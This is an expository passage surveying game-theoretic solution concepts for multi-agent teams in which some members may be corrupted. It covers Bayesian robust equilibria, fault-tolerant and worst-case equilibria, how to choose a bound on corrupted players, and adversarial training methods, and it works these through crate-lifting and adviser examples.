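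$$\Pr(\bar a \mid a, \hat\pi, \theta) = \prod_{i} \left[(1-\theta^i)\,\mathbf{1}[\bar a^i = a^i] + \theta^i\, \hat\pi^i(\bar a^i \mid H^i, \theta)\right]$$

The next state and the shared reward depend on $\bar a$. $V_\theta(s)$ is the team's value from state $s$ when the labels are $\theta$.

Honest agents don't see $\theta$, but they can learn about it. Agent $i$'s belief after history $H_t^i$ is $b_t^i(\theta) = p(\theta \mid H_t^i)$. When a new observation $o$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each $\theta$ by the probability of that observation under $\theta$, then rescales so that the beliefs add up to 1:

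$$b_{t+1}^i(\theta) = \frac{b_t^i(\theta)\,\Pr(o \mid \theta, H_t^i, a_t^i)}{\sum_{\theta'} b_t^i(\theta')\,\Pr(o \mid \theta', H_t^i, a_t^i)}$$

Suppose a robot assigns a 10 percent probability to its teammate being corrupted. In the current situation, an honest teammate would turn left 20 percent of the time and a corrupted one 90 percent of the time. If the teammate turns left, that probability rises to $0.09/(0.09+0.18)$, or one-third. If the same thing happens again, it rises to 69 percent.

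This calculation requires the other agents' policies, including the attacker's, which an agent doesn't have once the system is in use. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the belief from the agent's history, using the true labels, which are available during training. The estimates depend on which attackers were included in training.

Their solution concept is an *ex interim robust Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. After every history and in every state, the honest policies $\pi$ must solve

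$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid H)\, \min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)$$

The equilibrium is "Bayesian" because agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, "Markov perfect" because the policies must be optimal from every state, and "robust" because the attacker does as much harm as possible. As in a hidden-role equilibrium, the honest side uses a prior to average over who is corrupted but assumes the worst about what the attacker does, so it has no prior over the attacker's objective.

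Such an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many agents, states, observations and actions, the set of types is compact (as any finite set is), and the agents use stationary policies. The proof treats the attacker's interference as uncertainty about the environment, then applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's to allow for several equally good replies. Honest agents may have to randomise, for the same reason as in matching pennies.

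Li and colleagues compare this with an *ex ante* version, which replaces $p(\theta \mid H)$ with the original prior $p(\theta)$, so that agents never revise their beliefs. The term usually has a broader meaning, which includes plans that specify in advance how to respond to evidence, such as "follow adviser 1 until the advice fails, then adviser 2". The comparison here is only with agents that ignore what their observations reveal about the types.

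The main theoretical claim is that the ex interim policy *weakly dominates* the ex ante one as time goes to infinity. This means that for each possible $\theta$, once beliefs have converged to the truth,

$$V_\theta(\pi^{\text{ex interim}}) \ge V_\theta(\pi^{\text{ex ante}})$$

when each policy faces its own worst-case attacker. The stated conditions are that there are finitely many types and that each has a positive prior probability. The argument is short: an agent that knows $\theta$ can maximise $V_\theta$ directly, so a policy designed for an average over several types can't do better.

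This claim concerns the limit, so the ex interim policy could still do worse early on, while beliefs are wrong. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1 percent of an immediate one, so an advantage that appears only then adds little to the value at the start. The inequality also doesn't compare the payoffs that the two kinds of agent *expect*. Li and colleagues note that an ex ante policy can have a high expected value simply because its prior is optimistic. A crate-lifting team convinced that nobody is corrupted expects 10 from RRR, but it can get at most 6 if player 3 always picks S.

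The proof also makes two implicit assumptions. First, different types must lead to different observations, because beliefs converge to the truth only if they do. An attacker whose player acts exactly like an honest one leaves no evidence while it does so. Second, the ex interim policy must be the best one for the whole team, whereas the existence result concerns agents who each optimise individually. Otherwise, the inequality can fail. For example, if everyone knows that all three robots are honest, SSS is still an equilibrium and yields 6, while an ex ante team with an optimistic prior might play RRR and get 10. Choosing the best equilibrium for the team fixes this problem.

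Li and colleagues compute a policy by extending the standard recursion for values in a Markov game. Their "robust Harsanyi–Bellman equation" defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over the updated belief and minimised over the attacker's policy. Repeated updates converge if states, actions and beliefs are finite. In the practical algorithm, neural networks represent both sides' policies, and the attacker learns faster than the defenders so that it always stays close to its best reply. The policies converge with probability 1 under technical conditions, but they are not generally guaranteed to reach a global solution from finite data.

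### A continuum of aims

An agent trained only against the worst case may respond poorly to an attacker who wants something else. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, by Kiarash Kazari and György Dán, therefore extends the prior to the attacker's aim. Each agent's type is a number between 0 and 1. Type 0 wants to maximise the team's reward and type 1 wants to minimise it. Every number in between stands for some other reward function. (These numbers are only labels, so types 0.50 and 0.51 may want completely different things.)

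The solution concept is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium: every policy is optimal given the player's beliefs after every history, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Kazari and Dán evaluate a team policy $\pi$ by its Bayesian regret,

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(v,\theta)}\left[\max_{\pi'} V^{\pi', \rho} - V^{\pi, \rho}\right]$$

where $v$ is the corrupted agent, $\theta$ is its type, and $\rho$ is the policy it then follows. Regret is the amount the team loses by not knowing whom it faces. In the two-adviser example with $p = 0.2$ and one round, a fully informed client would always earn 10, so following adviser 1 has a regret of 2 and ignoring both has a regret of 4. For a given set of attacker policies, minimising regret is the same as maximising expected value, because the first term doesn't depend on $\pi$.

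No algorithm can train a team against infinitely many aims one by one. The other agents can't observe an attacker's reward function either, only the harm it does. Kazari and Dán therefore group attacks by the harm they do to a fixed *reference policy* $\pi_0$, the best policy for a team with no corrupted members. Let $V_{\max}$ be the value of $\pi_0$ when nobody interferes, and $V_{\min}^v$ the lowest value that agent $v$ can cause while everyone else keeps to $\pi_0$. The *severity* of an attack policy $\rho$ is

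$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{\max} - V^{\pi_0, \rho}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}^v}$$

Severity runs from 0 for a harmless policy to 1 for the most harmful one. Kazari and Dán divide this range into $K$ equal bands. Each combination of a corrupted agent and a band is one type, and one more type represents no attack. With $N$ agents, that makes $NK + 1$ types, or 21 for five agents and four bands. If the agents can observe the state, no band is empty, because mixing the most harmful policy with the cooperative one in varying proportions produces every level of severity in between.

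The team then holds a belief over these types and prepares for the worst attack in each band:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{z} b(z)\, \min_{\rho \in \Pi_z} V^{\pi, \rho}$$

where $\Pi_z$ is the set of attacks in band $z$. Compared with Li and colleagues' formula, the worst case now covers one band at a time instead of all possible attacks.

The crate-lifting example shows how much this helps and what it loses. Suppose the reference policy is RRR and a faulty player 3 picks S 30 percent of the time. The expected payoff is 7, and since the reference values run from 0 to 10, the severity is 0.3. With four bands, this fault belongs to the second, which covers severities above 0.25 and up to 0.5. If players 1 and 2 know the band and can use a shared random device, their best worst-case policy for this band is the same mixture as against a fully hostile player 3, mostly SS with a little RR, and it earns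 5.45. They would earn 7 against the actual fault if both picked R. With ten bands, the fault would belong to the third, where RR is the best choice and the loss disappears.

Kazari and Dán prove a general bound of this kind. If the team knows the band and uses the policy with the best worst case in it, its regret against any attack in band $k$ is at most

$$\frac{k}{K}\left(V_{\max} - V_{\min}^v\right)$$

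The team can always use $\pi_0$, which loses no more than the top of the band allows, and no policy can earn more than $V_{\max}$. With four bands, the bound for the mildest attacks is a quarter of what it would be with a single band, but the bound for the most severe band stays the same.

Severity summarises an attack in one number, so finer bands don't solve every problem. An attacker who spoils every lift in the morning and another who spoils every lift in the afternoon can have the same severity, but the team should respond to them differently. A belief over bands can't separate the two, though the policy also uses the agent's history, which may reveal the difference. Kazari and Dán say this limitation is why telling agents the true band didn't reliably help them against attacks they hadn't met in training. They also prove that attacks with very different severities must involve different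 behaviour, but the converse doesn't hold, and the bound is weak. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a gap of 10 in value guarantees a divergence of only 0.005 between the two policies' action probabilities.

The bands also depend on the reference policy, which isn't the policy the team ends up using. An attack that barely hurts $\pi_0$ may badly hurt its replacement. To train an attacker for a given band, the algorithm therefore has to run it in two settings. It minimises the new team's value while keeping the reference team's value between the limits $l$ and $h$ of the band:

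$$\min_{\rho} \; V^{\pi,\rho} - \lambda \log\left(V^{\pi_0,\rho} - l\right) - \lambda \log\left(h - V^{\pi_0,\rho}\right)$$

The logarithms add a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, that grows without limit as the attack approaches either edge of the band. The team trains against these attackers at the same time, and a second network learns to estimate the belief from each agent's history.

If the attacker controls several agents, Kazari and Dán treat them as one compound agent with a single severity, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. With three corrupted agents out of ten, there are 120 groups. Four severity bands for each bring the total to 481 types, including no attack, and the prior must assign a probability to each type.

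### Where the probabilities come from

This approach needs a prior that nobody has for a new kind of attacker. Kazari and Dán use a uniform prior over types during training. With five agents and four bands, that prior makes the probability of no attack 1 in 21, which no operator would accept as a literal estimate.

A Bayesian can reply that the client has to choose something, and that its choice can be compared with the probabilities that would justify it. Ignoring both advisers in a single round maximises the expected payoff only if $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. A client who believes that adviser 1 is probably honest and still ignores both gets a lower payoff on average. This is a good argument against disregarding what one knows about $p$. It is less persuasive when the client has no idea what $p$ is, because the client may then reasonably care more about avoiding a payoff of 0 than about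 an average it can't calculate.

A poor prior also matters less when there is time to learn. Suppose honest advice fails 10 percent of the time and corrupted advice 50 percent. Each time adviser 1's advice fails, the odds that adviser 1 is corrupted rise fivefold. A client who initially puts the probability of corruption at 20 percent reaches 56 percent after one failure, while one who starts at 0.1 percent needs five failures in a row to pass 50 percent. A client who starts at zero stays there, since Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. This is why Li and colleagues require a positive prior for every type, but a designer can't assign one to an aim they never thought of.

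When players need to coordinate, the outcome also depends on what they believe about each other's beliefs. Suppose player 1 in the crate game is certain that nobody is corrupted, but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that player 2 distrusts the others and will pick S. Player 1 expects player 3 to pick R. Picking R then earns player 1 an average of 3, and picking S earns 3.5, so it picks S. If players 2 and 3 in fact trust everyone and pick R, all three get 0, even though nobody was corrupted and nobody suspected that anyone was. Player 3 could have the same worry about player 1, and so on up the sequence of beliefs about beliefs that Harsanyi wanted to avoid.

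Assuming a common prior removes this problem. Defenders of the assumption hold that people with the same information should have the same beliefs, so any disagreement must come from different information. The assumption is plausible for robots that one designer programs with the same prior, but less plausible for agents from different companies. Harsanyi extended the theory to players with inconsistent beliefs and worked through an example of exploiting an opponent's mistaken beliefs.

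An equilibrium can exist without a common prior. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves this for a wide class of games that meet one condition. There must be a single reference distribution, under which types are independent, such that no player gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under it. With finitely many types, a uniform distribution meets this condition. With infinitely many types, an equilibrium may not exist, and the paper cites a game with finitely many actions that has none. Grouping a continuum of aims into finitely many types therefore helps ensure that an equilibrium exists, and also makes it easier to compute.

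A more serious difficulty is that an attacker can choose whom to corrupt. Li and colleagues describe the types as drawn by nature, but their threat model lets the attacker select $\theta$ at the start of the episode. If an attacker knows that the client has $p = 0.2$ and will follow adviser 1, it corrupts adviser 1, and the client gets 0 instead of the expected 8. Past frequencies don't protect the client, because the attacker's choice depends on how the client uses them. If we instead treat that choice as a move in the game, and the attacker wants to minimise the client's payoff in a single round, then in equilibrium it corrupts adviser 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The client ignores both advisers and gets 6, which it could have secured without any prior.

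## Equilibria that hold whichever k players are corrupted

The client could guarantee 6 without a prior because ignoring both advisers yields the same payoff whichever one is corrupted. Players can look for an equilibrium with a similar property if they have an upper bound $k$ on the number of corrupted players. They treat every attack within that bound as possible without assigning it a probability.

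An equilibrium that holds whichever k players are corrupted can be *fault-tolerant* or *worst-case*. In a fault-tolerant equilibrium, each honest player's policy is a best reply to every possible attack. In a worst-case equilibrium, no honest player can raise its lowest payoff across all attacks by unilaterally changing its policy. Many games have no fault-tolerant equilibrium. Worst-case equilibria exist in many more games, but the payoffs they guarantee can be low.

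### A best reply to every attack

Eliaz imagines a planner who emails several people in separate rooms, explaining the game they are about to play and recommending an action to each. Up to $k$ of them, the faulty players, may have missed or misunderstood the email. The recommended actions form a *k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium* if no player who understood the email has a reason to deviate when the other non-faulty players follow it, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do.

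In terms of payoffs, take any set $T$ of at most $k$ players, any behaviour $\tau_T$ of that set, any player $i$ outside it and any alternative $\sigma_i'$. The recommended strategies $\sigma$ must satisfy

$$u_i(\sigma_i, \tau_T, \sigma_{\text{rest}}) \ge u_i(\sigma_i', \tau_T, \sigma_{\text{rest}})$$

where "rest" means everyone who is neither $i$ nor in $T$. This is the Nash inequality repeated once for every attack.

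In the crate-lifting game with $k = 1$, player 1 has one teammate who follows the recommendation and one who may not. Its payoffs are:

| Honest teammate | Faulty teammate | Player 1 picks S | Player 1 picks R |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | 6 | 5 |
| S | R | 5 | 0 |
| R | S | 5 | 0 |
| R | R | 0 | 10 |

If the planner recommends SSS, only the top two rows matter, and S is better in both. The same holds for players 2 and 3, so SSS is 1-fault-tolerant. If the planner recommends RRR, the bottom two rows matter. R is better if the faulty teammate picks R, but S is better if it picks S, so RRR is not 1-fault-tolerant.

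With $k = 0$, the definition is the ordinary Nash condition. With $k = n-1$, every other player may be faulty, so each recommended action must be weakly dominant, meaning at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do. SSS does not meet this condition, because a player whose two teammates both pick R would rather pick R too.

The definition doesn't use a prior, so honest players can all follow the recommendation even if they disagree about who is faulty. This removes the earlier problem, in which one distrustful player ruined a lift that two trusting ones had begun. But RRR is still a Nash equilibrium, and players who are all convinced that nobody is faulty have no reason to deviate from it. Eliaz acknowledges this and offers a partial answer. To play an equilibrium that isn't fault-tolerant, each player has to predict what the other honest players believe about the faulty ones.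 Because this is hard, players may tend to coordinate on a fault-tolerant equilibrium, which doesn't require such predictions. In the crate game, a player who picks S only has to expect its honest teammates to pick S, whereas a player who picks R also has to expect them to trust everyone.

An *ex post* equilibrium applies the same idea to games with unknown payoffs. *VISER* describes it as a Nash equilibrium under every possible value of the unknown facts. If those facts are who is faulty and what the faulty players do, ex post equilibrium and fault tolerance are the same condition. The condition is easier to meet when fewer attacks are possible. For example, if a corrupted robot could only pick R, RRR would also meet it.

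### Protecting the payoff as well as the incentive

A player can have a best reply to every attack and still suffer badly from one. Eliaz gives the example of a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true valuation is weakly dominant, so truthful bidding is $k$-fault-tolerant for every $k$. Yet if one faulty bidder bids above everyone's valuation, the good no longer goes to the person who values it most, which defeats the auction's purpose. Eliaz therefore also requires that the outcome of the planner's mechanism remain acceptable after any $k$ players depart from the equilibrium.

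Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern introduced immunity, which protects the honest players' payoffs instead. Neither pure equilibrium of the crate game is 1-immune, since one player's deviation makes the others lose 10 points in RRR and 1 point in SSS.

The crate game does have a 1-immune equilibrium. In this mixed equilibrium, each player picks R with probability about 0.52, which makes every player indifferent between S and R. Since all players receive the same payoff, no single player's deviation changes what the others get, which is about 3.9 on average. SSS gives them 6 normally and at least 5 when one player is corrupted. A designer who insisted on immunity would still reject SSS for the mixed equilibrium, which is worse whether or not a player is corrupted, because immunity compares each payoff with what the same equilibrium normally gives. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013)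 relaxes the condition by letting honest players lose up to some amount $r$. SSS satisfies the relaxed condition with $r = 1$, while RRR needs $r = 10$.

The mixed equilibrium is immune but not fault-tolerant. If one teammate is certain to pick S while the other randomises, player 1 earns about 5.5 from S and only 2.4 from R. SSS, by contrast, is fault-tolerant but not immune.

In games with many steps, ordinary equilibria often rely on threats to punish anyone who deviates. Immunity also rules out some of these threats. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* points out that such a punishment may disregard the other players' payoffs. A corrupted player who doesn't mind being punished can then deliberately trigger it, causing the honest players to do much of the damage to each other.

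Halpern calls a set of strategies *(k,t)-robust* if it is both $k$-resilient and $t$-immune, where $t$ is the bound on corrupted players. Resilience to coalitions matters because one person may control several players, such as a laptop and a phone on the same network. Halpern gives a game in which everyone gets 1 if all play 0. If exactly two players play 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. All playing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can gain by switching to 1 together. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) also considers a stronger condition, under which no coalition can deviate in a way that benefits even one of its members.

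### When no such equilibrium exists

Two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each gets 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 if they collide. Both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. With $k = 1$, either driver may face a faulty one, so a fault-tolerant policy must be a best reply both to a driver who keeps left and to one who keeps right. The game has no 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium because the only best reply to either driver is to keep to the same side as that driver, and no policy, even a random one, can do this for both.

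Robust equilibria in Halpern's sense also may not exist. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust, and Halpern reports that existence is not guaranteed in general for any other pair of numbers. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* states that finding robust equilibria is undecidable in general for the games it studies, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether a game has one. It does give a method for games in which players care about their long-run average payoff.

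A designer who controls the rules can sometimes change the game so that a suitable equilibrium exists. Eliaz considers a planner whose ideal outcome depends on the players' preferences, which only the players know. Each player announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. If at least $n-k$ players agree on an outcome that suits the preferences they report, the planner chooses it, so $k$ faulty players can't block an honest majority. Exactly $k+1$ dissenters can overturn the choice, since at least one of them must be honest, but they must all agree on an outcome that none of them prefers according to the majority's report. If that report is true, no honest player gains by joining them. If neither rule applies, whoever announced the highest number picks the outcome. Somebody then usually has a reason to change their announcement, which prevents an equilibrium.

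This mechanism needs at least three players and $k < n/2 - 1$, so it takes at least five players to tolerate one fault, and ten players can tolerate three. It also works only for some of the planner's aims. For instance, the aim must allow any outcome that at least $n-1$ players rank first.

A trusted mediator can help in a similar way. In the Byzantine agreement problem, the general tells the mediator whether to attack, and the mediator tells all the soldiers. Halpern reports that if $n > 3k + 3t$, the players can replace the mediator with messages among themselves without knowing anyone's payoffs, which is useful when the attacker's aim is unknown. With $k = t = 1$, this takes at least seven players. Six are enough if the players know the payoffs and have a joint strategy that punishes everyone. Three are enough for an approximate version if the players have limited computing power and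 can use cryptography with a public-key infrastructure, a system for verifying who sent each message.

These remedies don't help the robots lift a crate if the physical task fixes the payoffs, because a corrupted robot can ignore any instructions it is sent and let go.

### The best worst case

Worst-case equilibrium drops the demand for a best reply to every attack. Let $W_i$ be player $i$'s lowest payoff over all attacks by at most $k$ other players:

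$$W_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) = \min_{T \not\ni i,\; |T| \le k}\; \min_{\tau_T}\; u_i(\sigma_i, \tau_T, \sigma_{\text{rest}})$$

The strategies form a worst-case equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative $\sigma_i'$,

$$W_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \ge W_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i})$$

Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed an equilibrium of this kind, the *robust-optimization equilibrium*, in 2006 for games with unknown payoffs. As *VISER* describes it, the players know a set of values the payoffs might take, and each player prepares for the worst values in that set. One can treat corruption in a one-shot game the same way. If players 1 and 2 don't know whether a corrupted player 3 will pick S or R, they in effect don't know which of two payoff tables applies.

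*VISER* notes Aghassi and Bertsimas's result that every ex post equilibrium is a robust-optimization equilibrium. Similarly, when players can be corrupted, every fault-tolerant $\sigma$ is a robust-optimization equilibrium. Against the attack that hurts player $i$ most when it plays $\sigma_i$, switching to $\sigma_i'$ wouldn't give player $i$ a higher payoff, and the worst case of $\sigma_i'$ is no better than its payoff against that attack. So player $i$ can't raise its worst case by switching. A Nash equilibrium that is $k$-immune is also a robust-optimization equilibrium, because each player's worst-case payoff is its normal payoff, which it can't beat by deviating alone even when nobody is corrupted.

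SSS is therefore a worst-case equilibrium of the crate game, with a worst case of 5. For RRR, the answer depends on the attacker's timing. Suppose first that the attacker is *blind*, meaning that it knows the players' policies but doesn't see their current actions before acting. If player 1's honest teammate picks R and player 1 picks S with probability $s$, its expected payoff is

- $5s$ if the corrupted player picks S;
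- $10(1-s)$ if the corrupted player picks R.

At RRR, $s = 0$ and the lower of these expressions is 0. As $s$ rises, the first grows and the second shrinks until they meet at $s = 2/3$, where both equal $10/3$. Player 1 can raise its worst case from 0 to $10/3$ on its own, so RRR is not a worst-case equilibrium.

The two expressions also show why worst-case equilibria exist when fault-tolerant ones may not. A fault-tolerant policy would need a single value of $s$ at which both lines are highest, but the first is highest at $s = 1$ and the second at $s = 0$. A worst-case policy only needs a value of $s$ that maximizes the lower of the two lines at each point, and such a value always exists.

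Every one-shot game with finitely many players and actions has a worst-case equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best worst-case reply to the others' policies. Player $i$'s expected payoff against any fixed attack is linear in the probabilities that make up $\sigma_i$. The minimum of linear functions is concave, so if two policies are both best for the worst case, every mixture of them is too. The set of best policies is therefore convex. It is also nonempty, and the mapping from the other players' policies to this set has a closed graph, so an equilibrium exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

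The drivers' only worst-case equilibrium for $k = 1$ is for each to toss a coin to choose a side, which guarantees an expected payoff of $1/2$ whatever the other does. But two honest drivers who follow it collide half the time, which they could avoid by trusting each other and both keeping left. Fault tolerance doesn't rule out such a loss either, since three honest robots get 6 each from SSS but would get 10 each from RRR if they trusted one another.

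A worst-case equilibrium doesn't necessarily have a high worst-case payoff either. If every player in the crate game uses the same policy, the game has three worst-case equilibria for $k = 1$ and a blind attacker. In these equilibria, each player picks R with probability 0, $1/3$ or about 0.52, and the worst-case payoffs are 5, 3.33 and 3.87 respectively. All the players would prefer the first equilibrium, but no player can reach it from either of the others by changing only their own policy.

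The problem is worse if the attacker is an *insider*, who sees the honest players' current actions before choosing. At RRR, if player 1 picks R, the insider picks S, and if player 1 picks S, the insider picks R. The payoff is 0 either way, and randomising doesn't help because the insider sees the result. Player 1 can't raise its worst case above 0, so RRR is now a worst-case equilibrium with the lowest payoff in the game. Anyone using this kind of equilibrium still has to choose among several, and should compare the values they guarantee.

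### Adversarially robust equilibria and how to learn them

Nika and colleagues propose the *Adversarially Robust Nash Equilibrium* (ARNEQ), a solution concept for Markov games with up to $k$ unknown corrupted players. They prove that it exists in general-sum Markov games, where the players' rewards need not be shared or opposed. They also give a "proof-of-concept" model-based method, which computes the equilibrium from a description of the transition probabilities and rewards, and prove that the method converges under standard assumptions.

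The more practical algorithm, *Adversarially Robust Training* (ART), uses independent learning based on stochastic gradient descent ascent, in which one side repeatedly adjusts its policy to raise a payoff while the other adjusts its policy to lower it. Both sides use noisy estimates from simulated play.

The crate game illustrates how gradient descent ascent behaves. Suppose player 1's honest teammate is fixed at R and $s$ starts near 0. The attacker does most harm by picking S, so player 1's payoff is $5s$ and player 1 should increase $s$. Once $s$ passes $2/3$, the attacker does more harm with R. The payoff is then $10(1-s)$, and player 1 should reduce $s$. If both sides take large steps, player 1 keeps overshooting $2/3$. Shrinking the steps over time or averaging past policies can settle the process in this example. When several honest players learn at once, the right value of $s$ also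 changes, because it depends on what the teammates have learned.

The one-shot argument is not enough to prove ARNEQ's existence theorem, because a policy in a Markov game affects which states the players reach later. Two policies can each be best in the worst case, while a policy that mixes their action probabilities state by state is worse than both. How much this matters depends partly on what the attacker can change during play.

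### Fears that cannot all come true

The function $W_i$ is defined separately for each player $i$, so each honest player prepares for the attack that is worst for itself. These attacks may be incompatible. Suppose player 3 controls a valve and may be corrupted. If it opens the valve, player 1's field floods and player 1 loses 5. If it shuts the valve, player 2's field dries out and player 2 loses 5. Player 1 can prevent its entire loss by building a wall at a cost of 3, and player 2 can do the same by building a tank, also at a cost of 3.

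In the worst-case equilibrium both players build, since each prefers a certain loss of 3 to a possible loss of 5. Together they always lose 6. If neither built, they would lose 5 in total whatever player 3 did, because the valve can't be open and shut at once, so an attack on one player makes the other's protection unnecessary.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the players care about. If they can't compensate each other, player 1 has good reason to build the wall, because player 2 being safe in a flood doesn't help player 1. If one organisation owns both fields, or the players share a reward, it is better to consider one worst case for the whole group.

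Robust Markov games have the same feature because, as *Robust multi agent reinforcement learning with model uncertainty* notes, nature always plays against each agent. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) proves that computing a robust Nash equilibrium, the worst-case equilibrium of such a game, is PPAD-hard even for two-player zero-sum matrix games with uncertain rewards. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general one-shot game. Ordinary zero-sum matrix games are easy to solve because one player's gain is the other's loss, but this structure is lost when each player assumes its own worst case. For example, if Column must pay Row between 2 and 4, Row assumes it will receive 2 and Column assumes it will pay 4, so their valuations of the same outcome don't sum to zero.

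Shared rewards don't remove the problem completely, because the players still consider different attacks. Player 1 knows that it is honest, so it considers attacks through player 2 or player 3, while player 2 considers attacks through player 1 or player 3. With $k = 1$, attacks through player 1 and player 2 can't both happen. A designer who writes all the policies in advance can instead minimise over one common list of attacks.

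### Choosing k

Someone has to supply $k$, and different choices can lead to completely different policies. These are the honest players' payoffs in the crate game against blind attackers who coordinate:

| Policy of each honest player | Nobody corrupted | Worst case, one corrupted | Worst case, two corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick R | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick S | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Pick R with probability 1/3 | 4.37 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

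A team that plays SSS because it planned for one corrupted player can get 0 if there are two. With $k = 2$, the only worst-case equilibrium is the policy in the bottom row, because each honest player has to allow for both teammates working against it. That policy is safe at any level of corruption, but it earns less than half as much as RRR when everyone is honest.

An equilibrium that tolerates two faults also tolerates one or none, but a worst-case equilibrium for one value of $k$ may not be one for a smaller $k$. The policy in the bottom row is a worst-case equilibrium for $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ but not for $k = 0$. If nobody is corrupted and a player's teammates follow that policy, the player earns 4.89 by always picking S but only 4.37 by following it too. *VISER* mentions that a robust-optimization equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game without uncertainty, meaning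 that no player can gain more than some amount $\epsilon$ by deviating. Here $\epsilon$ is about 0.52.

Choosing the bound $k$ also requires some of the judgment about which attacks are likely that a prior would have expressed. Setting $k = 1$ means preparing for an attack on any one robot and ignoring attacks on any two. This is sensible if the attacker needs physical access to each robot and has time to reach only one, but it makes little sense if all three run the same software, since a flaw that lets the attacker into one would probably let it into the others. A Bayesian could give the two-robot attack a small probability and weigh it by the damage it would do, whereas a bound either includes the attack in full or leaves it out.

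### One corrupted set, or a new one at every step

So far $T$ has been a single choice, which is enough for a one-step game. In a longer game, the attacker may have to keep the players it started with, or may be able to drop one and take over another.

Suppose a game has two steps. Corrupting player 2 makes the others lose 4 points at the first step and 1 at the second, while corrupting player 3 makes the others lose 1 and then 4. An attacker who must corrupt the same player at both steps causes a loss of 5 with either choice, but an attacker who can switch causes a loss of 8 by corrupting player 2 first and then player 3.

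An attacker who can switch is more harmful but easier to analyse. The backward construction of a Markov perfect equilibrium still works if it uses a worst-case equilibrium in each state's one-shot game and replaces each player's expected value with its worst-case value. The attacker's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, so the worst case for the whole game combines the worst cases at each state. A worst-case equilibrium in Markov policies therefore exists for any finite horizon.

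Researchers call uncertainty of this kind *s-rectangular*: nature can choose the worst model in each state independently. McMahan and colleagues show that computing a robust Nash equilibrium under s-rectangular uncertainty is equivalent to computing an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a *regularised* game, in which a term that depends on the policies modifies the payoffs. For example, suppose a player's rewards for its various actions are uncertain, and the vector of errors has length at most $\epsilon$. The worst-case expected reward of a policy $p$ is then

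$$p \cdot r - \epsilon \lVert p \rVert$$

The penalty is largest for a policy that always takes the same action and smallest for one that spreads its probability evenly, so preparing for the worst case makes the player randomise more. For games without a last step, *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2025) shows that a stationary robust Nash equilibrium exists when players care about their long-run average reward. The result assumes irreducibility, which roughly means that play can get from any state to any other.

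The backward procedure gives the wrong answer if the corrupted set is fixed. In the two-step example, it would count a loss of 4 at each step, although no attacker with a fixed set can cause both losses. Memory also helps when the set is fixed. A client who follows adviser 1 until the advice fails and then switches is guaranteed at least 90 over ten rounds, because one bad recommendation permanently identifies the corrupted adviser. If the corruption can move between advisers, the client can't infer anything about the next round from a bad recommendation, and the most the client can guarantee is 60, by ignoring both advisers.

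The client needs its memory to get the 90. Suppose instead that its policy depends only on the round number, and that in a given round it follows the two advisers with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and ignores both with probability $p_0$. Averaged over which adviser is corrupted, its payoff in that round is $5(p_1 + p_2) + 6p_0$, which is at most 6. Its worst case can't exceed its average, so a policy without memory can't guarantee more than 60 in total, even against a fixed attacker.

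Proving that an equilibrium exists for a fixed set therefore requires policies that depend on the history of play. With a finite horizon, one can list every complete plan for every player and treat the choice among plans as a one-shot game, to which the earlier argument applies. However, the number of plans grows very quickly, and the result shows only that the players' choices are best when judged from the start of play. Once evidence has ruled out some of the possible corrupted sets, the attack that was worst at the start may no longer be possible, and players may want to revise their plans.

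### An adversary that chooses when to strike

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a switching attacker. Its framework, MARTA, trains a team of $N$ agents with a shared reward against two further players. A *Switcher* decides in each state whether to make an agent fail, and which one. An *Adversary* then chooses the failed agent's action, either at random or to do as much harm as possible, while the other agents follow their own policies. Both extra players are used only in training, so that the team learns to cope with malfunctions.

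At most one agent fails at a time, but the Switcher can pick a different one at the next step. Each failure costs it $c$. If $R$ is the team's reward and $g_t$ is the Switcher's choice at step $t$, with 0 for no failure, its objective is to maximise

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(R(s_t, a_t) + c\,\mathbf{1}[g_t \ne 0]\right)\right]$$

In a one-step version of the crate game, an attack on RRR reduces the reward by 10 and an attack on SSS reduces it by 1. With $c = 2$, the Switcher attacks RRR but not SSS, so the team gets 0 from RRR and 6 from SSS. With $c = 12$, it attacks neither, so the team can return to RRR. Somebody still has to choose $c$, just as with $k$. Mguni and colleagues say that as $c$ approaches 0, the Switcher gains from causing failures in every state, and the team becomes highly cautious.

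Since the right cost isn't always obvious, they also offer a version with a fixed budget of failures during training. The remaining budget is part of the state, so the Switcher can decide whether to cause a failure now or save it for a state where it would do more damage. The game stays Markov because the number of failures left is the only relevant fact about the past.

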